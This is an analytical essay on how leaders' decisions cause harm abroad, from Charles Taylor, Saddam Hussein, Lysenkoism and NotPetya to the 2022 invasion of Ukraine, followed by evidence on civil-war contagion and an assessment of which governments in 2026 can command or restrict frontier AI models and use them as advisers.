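The judges found that prosecutors had not proved that Taylor helped plan the 1991 invasion or that he later had effective command of the rebels. The rebels also had other sources of weapons, though the judges thought these much less important. But from August 1997 Taylor received daily security briefings and sat on a West African committee that was following the war, so he knew about the murders, rapes and amputations committed by the rebels he was supporting. The court found him guilty of planning crimes and of aiding and abetting them, according to its successor, the Residual Special Court for Sierra Leone. His case shows that a leader can bear heavy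 responsibility for harm abroad without commanding the people who inflict it.

Taylor needed couriers, drivers, radio operators, a security chief and contacts in Burkina Faso. Two of the men who carried out his orders, Joseph Marzah and Varmuyan Sherif, later testified against him, but at the time so few people refused to take part that the trade continued. Arms embargoes by the United Nations and West African states also failed to stop it, because smugglers could still cross the closed border. Taylor took part in the peace talks while he was arming the rebels, and in 2000 he privately advised their new leader to promise to disarm but "not do it in reality".

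The war ended in January 2002, after British troops intervened, the UN sent a large peacekeeping force and the Security Council imposed sanctions on Liberia. By then Taylor had also called in the Sierra Leonean rebels to fight his enemies in Liberia and Guinea. He resigned in 2003 and received a 50-year prison sentence in 2012 (UN News, *Special Court sentences former Liberian leader Charles Taylor to 50 years*, 2012).

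### Saddam Hussein invades Kuwait

Iraq came out of its war with Iran deep in debt, and by 1990 Saddam Hussein was accusing Kuwait of driving down the price of oil by pumping too much. On 2 August he sent in the Republican Guard, an elite force under his close control, and it took the country within about two days. Saddam held so much personal power that even the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, had no chance to object. Al-Khazraji later said that he had learned of the invasion only after it had begun.

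Saddam Hussein's decision to invade Kuwait in 1990 harmed Kuwaitis within hours and people elsewhere in the region soon after. Ground fighting reached the Saudi town of Khafji, and Iraq fired 42 missiles at Israeli cities, so *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) counts Saudi Arabia and Israel among the sites of the war. The price of oil roughly doubled within three months of the invasion. Saudi Arabia withdrew privileges from Yemeni workers after Yemen declined to support the use of force against Iraq, and at least 800,000 of them went home to a poor country that had relied on their wages. Most of the Palestinians in Kuwait, several hundred thousand people, fled or had to leave. The invasion led to these expulsions, but the Saudi and Kuwaiti governments chose to carry them out.

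An embargo failed to persuade Saddam Hussein to withdraw from Kuwait, and a US-led coalition drove his army out in February 1991. Estimates of the number of Iraqi soldiers killed vary widely, but many are in the tens of thousands. Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years. A UN commission awarded $52.4 billion in compensation to about 1.5 million claimants, and Iraq did not finish paying until 2022. D in the earlier inequality was enormous, but most of it fell on other Iraqis.

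### Stalin backs a false theory, and China copies it

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on characteristics they had acquired from their surroundings. Stalin supported him, and in 1948 edited the speech in which Lysenko declared victory over the geneticists. Stalin's handwritten changes survive in the archives. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs. The country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had already died in prison in 1943.

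After 1949 China's new Communist government brought in Soviet advisers and textbooks, and Lysenko's biology came with them. In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao promoted eight rules for farming. One told farmers to plant crops very close together, which fitted Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. They do compete, and many of the crowded plants died. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed at least 15 million people, and many estimates are 30 million or more.

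Lysenko's ideas probably account for only a small part of this toll. Most historians put more blame on officials who reported false harvest figures and then took grain the farmers needed to eat, and on the transfer of farm workers to projects such as making steel. Stalin's share of the blame is smaller still. He died five years before Mao issued the rules, and at a 1956 conference in Qingdao the Chinese authorities had allowed geneticists to teach and do research again, so Mao could have asked them for advice.

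Lysenko's case shows that a ruler's endorsement can spread a bad idea to another country and outlast the ruler. The idea could do harm in China only because Mao adopted it and few people dared to contradict him; Soviet soldiers did not have to enforce it. Chinese leaders abandoned the worst farming policies in the early 1960s, after the famine had become impossible to ignore. Lysenko kept his influence in Moscow until Khrushchev fell in 1964.

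### NotPetya escapes from Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to install the NotPetya malware on its customers' computers. NotPetya collected passwords and exploited a flaw in Windows to spread to other machines on the same network. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

Many international companies had offices in Ukraine that were on the same network as their offices elsewhere. Within hours, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck had lost systems around the world. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day, which suggests that the hackers either misjudged how far the malware would spread or did not care.

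The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of its intelligence service, the GRU, over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility. No public evidence shows that Vladimir Putin ordered or approved NotPetya, so it is much better evidence about how harm spreads than about what a leader decided. It also shows that a small team could do damage on several continents long before today's AI-assisted hacking, and that a member who refused to take part would have had far less power to stop the attack than the number of victims might suggest.

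Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited three months before the outbreak, but the malware could still spread with stolen passwords. The outbreak died down because NotPetya mostly moved within connected networks and ran out of new machines to reach, not because anyone switched it off everywhere at once. Maersk recovered partly by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected a server with an intact copy of data the company needed to rebuild its network.

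### Putin invades Ukraine

Three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin had his senior officials stand up one by one on television and support recognising two breakaway regions. When his foreign intelligence chief stumbled over his answer, Putin corrected him. On 24 February 2022, Putin announced the invasion himself. The decision was almost certainly his, though it took well over 100,000 soldiers to carry it out.

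By the end of 2024 the UN had verified more than 12,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine and believed the real number was considerably higher. Many more soldiers had died. About 5.7 million Ukrainians were refugees at the end of 2022, most of them in Europe. The European Union gave them the right to live and work there within weeks of the invasion, so they did not have to wait for years in camps.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also harmed people far beyond Ukraine by raising food and energy prices. The two countries had together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and the UN's index of food prices reached a record in March 2022. Families in countries that import most of their grain, such as Lebanon and Somalia, had to pay more for food. Prices were already rising before the invasion, so the war does not explain the whole increase. In Europe, gas prices reached more than ten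 times their usual level in August 2022. Much of that increase followed later Russian decisions to cut deliveries, which gave the leader who started the war another way to raise costs for other countries.

Ukrainian resistance forced Russian troops to withdraw from around Kyiv within six weeks, but the war continued. Other governments did more to limit the harm from high food and gas prices. In July 2022, Turkey and the UN brokered a deal that let nearly 33 million tonnes of food leave Ukrainian ports before Russia quit the agreement a year later. European countries found other suppliers of gas.

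### Whether a war next door raises the risk of war at home

The war in Sierra Leone is one example of a more general pattern, in which civil wars cluster geographically. *Civil wars cluster around the Equator* (Buhaug, Gleditsch and Tollefsen, 2026) found two clusters of violence in 2025, one in Africa just north of the Equator and another further north in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. But clusters could form even if no war ever spread, because poverty, which makes civil war more likely, also clusters.

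An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose that half of all countries are poor and that no war causes another. In a poor country, a civil war starts in 6% of years, and there is a war next door in 30% of years. For a rich country, the figures are 1% and 5%. A researcher who ignored income would still find that civil wars start in 5.3% of years in countries with a war next door and in only 3.1% in other countries. The difference would disappear if the researcher compared poor countries only with other poor countries.

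Buhaug and Gleditsch made this kind of comparison for 1950 to 2001 in *Contagion or Confusion?*. They counted any conflict between a government and an organised opposition that killed at least 25 people in a year. Before they accounted for other differences between countries, a country with a conflict next door was nearly twice as likely as others to have a new one of its own. Once they accounted for each country's income, political system and population, the estimated effect shrank by 30% but remained statistically significant. In their kind of model, a 30% reduction would turn a ratio of 1.9, for example, into about 1.6.

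The effect remained in two further checks. One compared each country only with itself in other years, and the other paired countries that had a conflict next door with the most similar countries that did not. But neither check can rule out a shock that hits two neighbours at the same time, such as a fall in the price of a crop that both export.

Hegre and colleagues had earlier found that income and political systems fully explained the clusters. Buhaug and Gleditsch think this was partly because that research covered only major civil wars. Researchers also disagree about what happens when several neighbours are at war. Buhaug and Gleditsch found that one neighbouring conflict raised a country's risk of civil war, but further ones added little. *Conflict Environments and Civil War Onset*, which uses a score for how near the violence is and how long its effects have been building up, concludes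 that the risk keeps rising. If Buhaug and Gleditsch are right, ending one of three neighbouring wars would do little to reduce the risk for the country in the middle.

### What carries the risk across the border

Some of the best statistical evidence on how civil wars spread concerns ethnic ties. Buhaug and Gleditsch found that a conflict was more likely to spread to a country whose people had ethnic links to those in the conflict zone. The risk was also about twice as high when the neighbouring war was over territory rather than control of the government. Bosker and de Ree (2014), in *Ethnicity and the spread of civil war*, estimate that an ethnic civil war in a neighbouring country raises the risk of one at home by 4 to 6 percentage points, a large increase for such a rare event, and find that only ethnic wars tend to spread. A leader who arms a separatist group abroad may therefore endanger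 every country where members of the same ethnic group live.

People can also copy a rebellion they have only heard about. Weidmann (2015) used international phone calls to measure contact between countries, and found that ethnic conflict in the countries people called most raised the risk of ethnic conflict in their own. The effect was about as large as that of being neighbours. Phone calls are only a rough measure of who learned what from whom, but the result suggests that people can imitate rebellions in countries that don't border their own.

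The evidence that refugees cause conflict is much weaker than political speeches suggest. Salehyan and Gleditsch found that countries with more refugees from neighbouring states were more likely to have a civil war. But Buhaug and Gleditsch found that the number of refugees did not help explain where conflict spread. In *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict*, Zhou and Shaver (2021) studied conflict within countries, using the locations of 1,460 refugee sites and of violent events between 1990 and 2018. They found no evidence that hosting refugees made new conflict more likely, or made existing conflict longer or deadlier.

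When a country's refugee sites were all in one province, that province was half as likely to see a new conflict as similar provinces in countries without such sites. Zhou and Shaver think aid, trade and a stronger government presence explain this, and satellite images of lights at night suggest that these provinces did develop faster. They also found that provinces that would later host refugees were not already more peaceful, which is evidence against the possibility that refugees simply went to safer places. The data cover visible refugee communities but not refugees scattered through big cities, so Zhou and Shaver can't rule out trouble there.

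Central Africa in the 1990s shows why single examples can mislead. Armed Rwandans among the refugees in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo helped bring war there, but Tanzania had no civil war even though refugees from the same region increased the population of its western part by more than half.

Arms smuggling is harder to study statistically because smugglers do not report their shipments. Buhaug and Gleditsch mention cheap weapons as a possible cause but do not measure them. The Taylor trial may be better evidence because the judges could trace particular shipments to particular attacks. They found that his supplies also helped the rebels capture more weapons, so counting only what crossed the border would understate his contribution.

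Black took a similar approach to many wars. He read what specialists had written about 665 pairs of conflicts that were close together in time and place. For 162 pairs, at least one specialist had written that the earlier conflict helped cause the later one. He then removed the pairs in which the later conflict had killed fewer than 1,000 people, which left his 84 cases, or about one in eight of the original pairs.

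Black found deliberate action by a government in 67 of the 84 cases, and judged that in 57 of them the war would probably not have spread without it. These are one researcher's judgements, and studying only wars that spread cannot show why others did not. To address this, Black also studied Central America between 1978 and 1996, where most conflicts stayed within national borders despite refugees, smuggled weapons and ethnic ties. He concluded that the best explanation was that governments there had mostly not taken the actions that spread wars elsewhere.

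### The economic damage

Federle and colleagues studied 150 years of wars and their effects on 60 economies. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting takes place falls by almost 10% compared with its earlier trend, and consumer prices rise by about 20%. Output also falls by 2% in a trading partner whose imports from the war site had been worth 3% of its own GDP. Countries that neither trade much with the war site nor border it are largely unaffected.

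Small losses in many countries can add up to more than the loss in the country where a war is fought. Ten close trading partners, each with an economy as large as that country's, would together lose about twice as much output as it does. Federle and colleagues also found that output did not fall on average in countries fighting abroad, presumably because military spending made up for lost trade. A leader who attacks another country may therefore harm bystanders' economies more than the attacking country's, at least until the fighting or sanctions reach home.

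Economic trouble can cause wars as well as follow them. To account for this, Federle and colleagues looked separately at wars between states and left out six that governments had started for short-term economic reasons. The results barely changed, which makes it more likely that the wars caused the losses. Civil wars, however, often began after inflation had been rising and growth slowing. An invasion may therefore raise prices in a distant country and cause hardship that makes a civil war there more likely, though nobody has shown how often this happens.

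### Who could have stopped the harm

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Who could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for rebels (Taylor) | Months to years | Mainly neighbouring countries | Couriers, foreign suppliers, diamond buyers, peacekeepers |
| Direct attack (Saddam Hussein) | Hours | The neighbour, then anywhere in missile range | His generals, if he had told them, or states able to deter him |
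| Copied doctrine (Stalin) | Years | Governments that trusted the source | Scientists and officials in the copying country, and its leader |
| Malware (NotPetya) | Minutes to hours | Any connected network | The hackers, the tax software company, firms that separated their networks |
| Refugees (Putin) | Days to weeks | Mostly nearby countries | Host governments and aid agencies, by reducing hardship rather than blocking escape |
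| Food and energy prices (Putin) | Days to months | Importers worldwide | Countries with reserves, other suppliers, mediators |

When harm spreads slowly across borders, outsiders have time to act. Beardsley (2011), in *Peacekeeping and the contagion of armed conflict*, found that the risk of armed conflict rose by more than 70% when a neighbouring country had a recent conflict without peacekeepers, and did not rise significantly when peacekeepers were there. Governments may send peacekeepers to places where they expect to succeed, so peacekeeping may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the finding suggests that outsiders can contain a civil war without ending it first. The NotPetya malware, by contrast, did most of its damage before outsiders could have organised a response.

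These harms also differ in how many people they require. An invasion on the scale of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine takes well over 100,000 soldiers, who could refuse in large numbers, and gunrunning takes a chain of accomplices. Malware takes very few people. Once people abroad have adopted a false doctrine, it can keep doing harm without the staff of the leader who first promoted it. Replacing helpers with AI would therefore remove more people who might refuse from an invasion than from a cyberattack.

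### Decisions that stayed at home

Cases like these five are famous because the harm spread to other countries, so they can't show how often a leader's bad decision has that effect. Many bad decisions have done most of their damage at home. In 1987 Burma's ruler, Ne Win, suddenly made several common banknotes worthless and then issued new ones in denominations divisible by nine, reportedly because he thought the number was lucky. Many Burmese lost their savings, but neighbouring economies were hardly affected. The deaths in Mao's famine were also overwhelmingly within China.

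A fairer test would start with a random sample of leaders from a data set such as Archigos. Researchers would list each leader's most important decisions without looking at the results, then trace the harm at home and abroad. They would have to include near misses, such as malware that a security team caught in time, and ask in each case whether another leader in the same position would have made the same decision. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether a reckless decision has a one in five or a one in five hundred chance of seriously hurting foreigners.

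## Which leaders can command the strongest AI systems

A leader who wants to use AI against another country first needs access to it, and in late 2026 very few countries develop the strongest systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

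### Who has the models and the chips

Most of the hardware is American too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where AI chips are, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them. The count of notable models comes from Stanford's AI Index, as reported in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
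| Share of AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% (all companies) |
| Notable models in 2025 | 50 | 30 |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies had openly bought about a million more, which brings the total to about 1.7 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at about the same level, so a Chinese leader who seized every AI chip in the country might only have matched the computing power of one American company.

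The five American companies in the table are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A president who wanted to put pressure on either company could put it on its cloud providers instead.

The American lead in models looks smaller on some measures. According to MeriTalk, the AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. That matches the gap between two scores CIW gives, 1,503 and 1,464, which come from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. On such a scale, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. These votes measure which chatbot people like, and are weak evidence of which model is better at hacking a power company.

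For most of the world's leaders, the more important gap is between closed models, which run only on servers their developers control, and open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's general index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives six to seven months as of October, but it uses different tests, so it is not clear whether the gap is still closing. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still "significantly less capable" than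 the strongest closed American models.

All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let outsiders test. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, because they test new models before selling them. If an American company holds its model back for three months and a Chinese company releases a comparable one after one month of testing, a seven-month gap between release dates means the American company had its model nine months earlier. A government with early access to the American model would share the extra two months of lead.

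### What an American president can do

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

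Three days later Trump signed a memorandum about using the models. It directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This matters more to people abroad than the testing does, because the power to delay a model's release doesn't let a president use it to attack anyone.

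The US government has shown that it can restrict who uses a company's AI models. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

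The letter cited national security but gave no details. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, describes reports that Amazon had told the administration about a way around the models' safeguards, and that the White House was worried about Chinese access. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

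Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. On 26 June about 20 companies received the model, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default", RANE notes. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

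The autumn measures are more about organisation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order on 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The leaders of several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

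On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The announcement gave it no new legal powers over companies, but it put officials who already had such powers into one group directly under the president.

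### Licensing in practice

A licensing authority normally decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it and when it can go on sale. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now makes all three decisions for frontier models. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. OpenAI was free to refuse the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

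Conner's think tank is on the left, and he is especially worried about Trump, who he says has a record of punishing enemies. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion about the June order. The foundation is friendlier to the administration, so the argument doesn't depend on disliking Trump.

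The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, which makes the system harder to judge. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that officials could secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner and not the other. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a president could decide which allies can test their defences against the newest AI.

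The administration, by contrast, presents its policy as checking for dangerous hacking abilities with the companies' help. In the June order, it credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation, and promises to work "collaboratively" with them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. Trump has also opposed efforts to slow AI down because he thinks they would help China.

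This account has some legal support. A writer in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would have quickly blocked any attempt. The interruptions were also short. Anthropic lost its models for less than three weeks, and OpenAI waited about two weeks for its full launch. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

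Still, a company with billions of dollars at stake may not want to wait for a court. The June events show that the executive branch can stop a frontier model within hours and can influence who gets the next one. They are weaker evidence about Trump's personal power, since the Commerce Department issued the order and White House offices made the request. If a company declined to take part, released a covered model anyway and faced no consequences, the administration's description of participation as "voluntary" would be the more accurate one.

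A president who wants to use a model abroad needs access to it as well as the power to stop its release. The government can buy access, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put some government orders ahead of a company's other orders. It is unclear whether that law could force a developer to retrain a model for a purpose the developer objects to. It is also unclear whether the limits some companies place on military use of their models would hold against a determined president.

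### What a Chinese leader can do

Xi Jinping has broader powers over Chinese companies than Trump has over American ones. He leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and the party has branches inside most large private companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must also help security agencies that ask for data, and need official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

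China has had something close to an overt licensing system for AI since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it can offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, calls this a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. It fears that US government vetting of models could develop in the same direction.

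The Chinese authorities have also shown that they will act against the most powerful people in business. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company that was about to raise more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. Xi reportedly made the decision himself. A Chinese AI executive who received an improper order from Beijing would remember this example and would have no independent court to appeal to.

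But Xi can only command what Chinese companies have. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Chinese companies can make up some of the difference by renting chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow this. However, Chinese police cannot reach those chips, and a foreign government could cut off the service in a crisis.

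Beijing has even less control over open-weight models once companies have published them. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model at that point. Xi could forbid future releases, but he could not take back a copy that a neighbouring government had already downloaded.

Trump leads the country with the better models and most of the chips, but he has to deal with companies that can sue him, hire former judges and complain to the press. Xi faces much less resistance from Chinese companies, but their models are several months behind. The gap in power between the two leaders could be smaller than the gap in technology suggests, because a weaker model that a leader can use at once may be more useful to him than a stronger one whose owner objects.

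### Leaders who buy access

Rich states without frontier developers can buy chips and host data centres. The rulers of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia don't need to pressure their countries' AI companies, because they or their relatives already run them. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs the country's main AI company, G42. Its Saudi equivalent, Humain, belongs to a state fund chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

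The leaders of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend on the United States for advanced AI chips. The United States tightened its chip controls on both countries in 2023, as ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, G42's allowance would equal only about 2% of the computing power Google held at the end of that year. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, argues that a worldwide shortage of AI chips has given the United States more leverage over who gets them.

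Hosting a data centre also does not give a ruler command of the models that run there. Soldiers could seize the building, which is the danger Amodei had in mind when he ranked such states third. But they would still need a usable copy of the model and engineers who could run the system, and Nvidia would stop sending replacement chips. A ruler who only rents American AI could lose access suddenly, as customers all over the world lost Fable 5 on the evening of the June order.

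### Whether a lead of months is enough

Concentrating access to the strongest AI systems could give a few leaders great power over everyone else, while spreading access could give many leaders some power. Which risk is more serious depends partly on how fast potential victims can protect themselves. Suppose a new closed model can find a dangerous flaw in the software that runs power stations, an open-weight model can find it six months later, and power companies start repairs as soon as the closed model exists. Leaders with the closed model could exploit the flaw until it was repaired, but those with only the open-weight model could do so only if repairs took more than six months.

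| Time needed for repairs | Only leaders with the closed model can attack | Leaders with the open-weight model can attack too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | Never |
| 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |

The danger comes entirely from the few leaders with the strongest AI systems if repairs are quick, but mostly from other leaders if repairs are slow. Countries with few engineers and old equipment are likely to be in the lower rows of the table, exposed first to a superpower and then to their neighbours.

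The assumption that repairs start immediately is optimistic. The June order creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, which would help if it shared the fixes widely. But a president who wanted to use a flaw against another country would have a reason to keep it secret, and the power companies might then not learn of it until somebody attacked them. This makes the limits on what officials can do with a model during their 30 days of early access important. The order calls for restrictions on use, but the public cannot check them because the framework is secret.

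A six-month lead in AI favours attacks that need little equipment and few people. It gives a leader plenty of time for a cyberattack. NotPetya, for example, did most of its damage in hours. The lead is much less useful in a conventional war. Saddam Hussein's army took Kuwait in two days, but he had spent years building it. By the time a leader had put a new model into thousands of drones and trained crews to maintain them, rivals would probably have a model just as good.

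Measuring a lead in months also leaves out differences in scale. A ruler who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on 1,000 H100s has about one five-thousandth of Google's computing power. That could be enough to attack a hospital network, but not to search all of a rival's software at once or run millions of AI workers. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a small state that buys the same number of chips each year will fall behind in scale even if its models stay only six months behind.

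For now, the spread of strong models seems to be the more widespread danger, though their concentration in a few hands seems the more extreme one. Almost any government can get a model that would have been close to the frontier earlier in the year, and it can do serious damage with one if its neighbour's defences are poor. The US government has few ways to prevent this. The White House framework reportedly does not yet cover open-source models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only limited ways to regulate them. Only a leader whose country is far ahead in both models and chips could hope to overpower many countries at once. The average gap of seven months is probably too short for that, unless self-improving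 AI widens it.

### What to measure

The published gaps come mostly from general tests of released models. An outside body could provide more useful measurements by testing each company's strongest models every few months, including unreleased ones, on the abilities that could do the most harm abroad. If open-weight models consistently matched them within three months, policies that relied on keeping a lead would look weak. If the gap instead grew from seven months to 14 and then to 20, the worry about one dominant leader would be much more serious.

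Governments could publish how long they had each model before the public did and what kinds of work their agencies used it for. Security researchers could measure how long power companies, banks and hospitals in different countries take to repair a serious flaw. Those measurements would show which rows of the table are realistic.

The hardest thing to measure is how far a leader can make a company obey. Researchers could start by listing every known government request to an AI company, whether the company refused, and what happened to the company in the following year. The list would miss requests that both sides kept secret, which in China might be nearly all of them. A company that expects punishment may also do what the leader wants before anyone asks, so a short list of refusals could mean that leaders ask for little or that companies are afraid to refuse.

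## Whether AI advice makes leaders' decisions about war better or worse

Leaders can also use a frontier model as an adviser. A prime minister who would never order a cyberattack might still ask a model whether a neighbouring country is bluffing. In the earlier inequality, advice mainly changes p, the leader's estimate of the chance of success. Many disastrous wars began with leaders greatly overestimating that chance.

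### Why rulers get bad information

People who fear a ruler tend to tell him what he wants to hear. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models how this distorts the information that reaches the top, and compares the model with Soviet grain figures from 1928 to 1940. If five levels of officials each exaggerate the harvest figure they receive by 5%, the ruler sees a figure 28% too high.

Fear also affects whom a ruler appoints. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model a ruler who picks an adviser without knowing whether the adviser secretly sympathises with the opposition. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, and falls if he takes a risky decision while vulnerable. A good adviser reads the situation correctly 90% of the time and a poor one 60%. If both advisers are honest, a ruler who follows their advice falls 2% of the time with the good one (0.2 × 0.1) and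 8% with the poor one (0.2 × 0.4).

But a good adviser who sees signs of danger can be 69% sure that the danger is real. If he says all is well, he will probably bring the ruler down, and the next government may reward him. The poor adviser can only be 27% sure, so he is unlikely to gain from betrayal. If the good adviser hides the danger 40% of the time he sees it, the ruler's risk rises to 9.2%, and the poor adviser becomes the safer choice. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rational ruler might prefer a poor adviser.

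Repression makes the problem worse. A ruler who has jailed or killed opponents has more to fear from losing power, so he cares more about loyalty and ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble". They think this happened to Vladimir Putin before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and they compare it with Saddam Hussein's decision to invade Kuwait. The theory explains how such mistakes can happen, but the evidence about Putin's circle is largely anecdotal. There were also often reasonable arguments at the time for wars that look foolish afterwards.

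In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. Their uncertainty may protect him at home, but a foreign enemy could still know the state of his army better than he does.

### Evidence that advisers affect wars

Radtke (2014), in *War is Bad Advice*, collected data on 2,052 defence ministers from 1945 to 2000. More personalist regimes had more ministers who showed signs of being cronies, such as an old friendship with the leader or little relevant experience. They also had more ministers who eventually went to prison or were killed.

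Governments with a crony as defence minister had about 19% higher odds of starting a militarised dispute, and those with a purged minister about 13% higher. When Radtke accounted for both factors, the link between personalism and starting disputes almost disappeared. Bad advice could therefore be one reason personalist regimes start more conflicts, along with violent leaders and weak domestic audiences.

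These were preliminary results from a doctoral project, and the effects were small in absolute terms, at most 0.2 percentage points for a given pair of states in a year. The measure of purges is also flawed because it can include purges that a war caused, such as when a leader jails a minister because the war went badly.

How a government organises its advice may matter as much as who gives it. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews a book by Tyler Jost that covers 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Jost found that leaders achieved more of their goals in international crises when diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers could all reach the leader and check each other's claims. Whether a country had this arrangement predicted success better than whether it was a democracy. Lyndon Johnson, by contrast, sidelined the National Security Council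 and discussed Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches.

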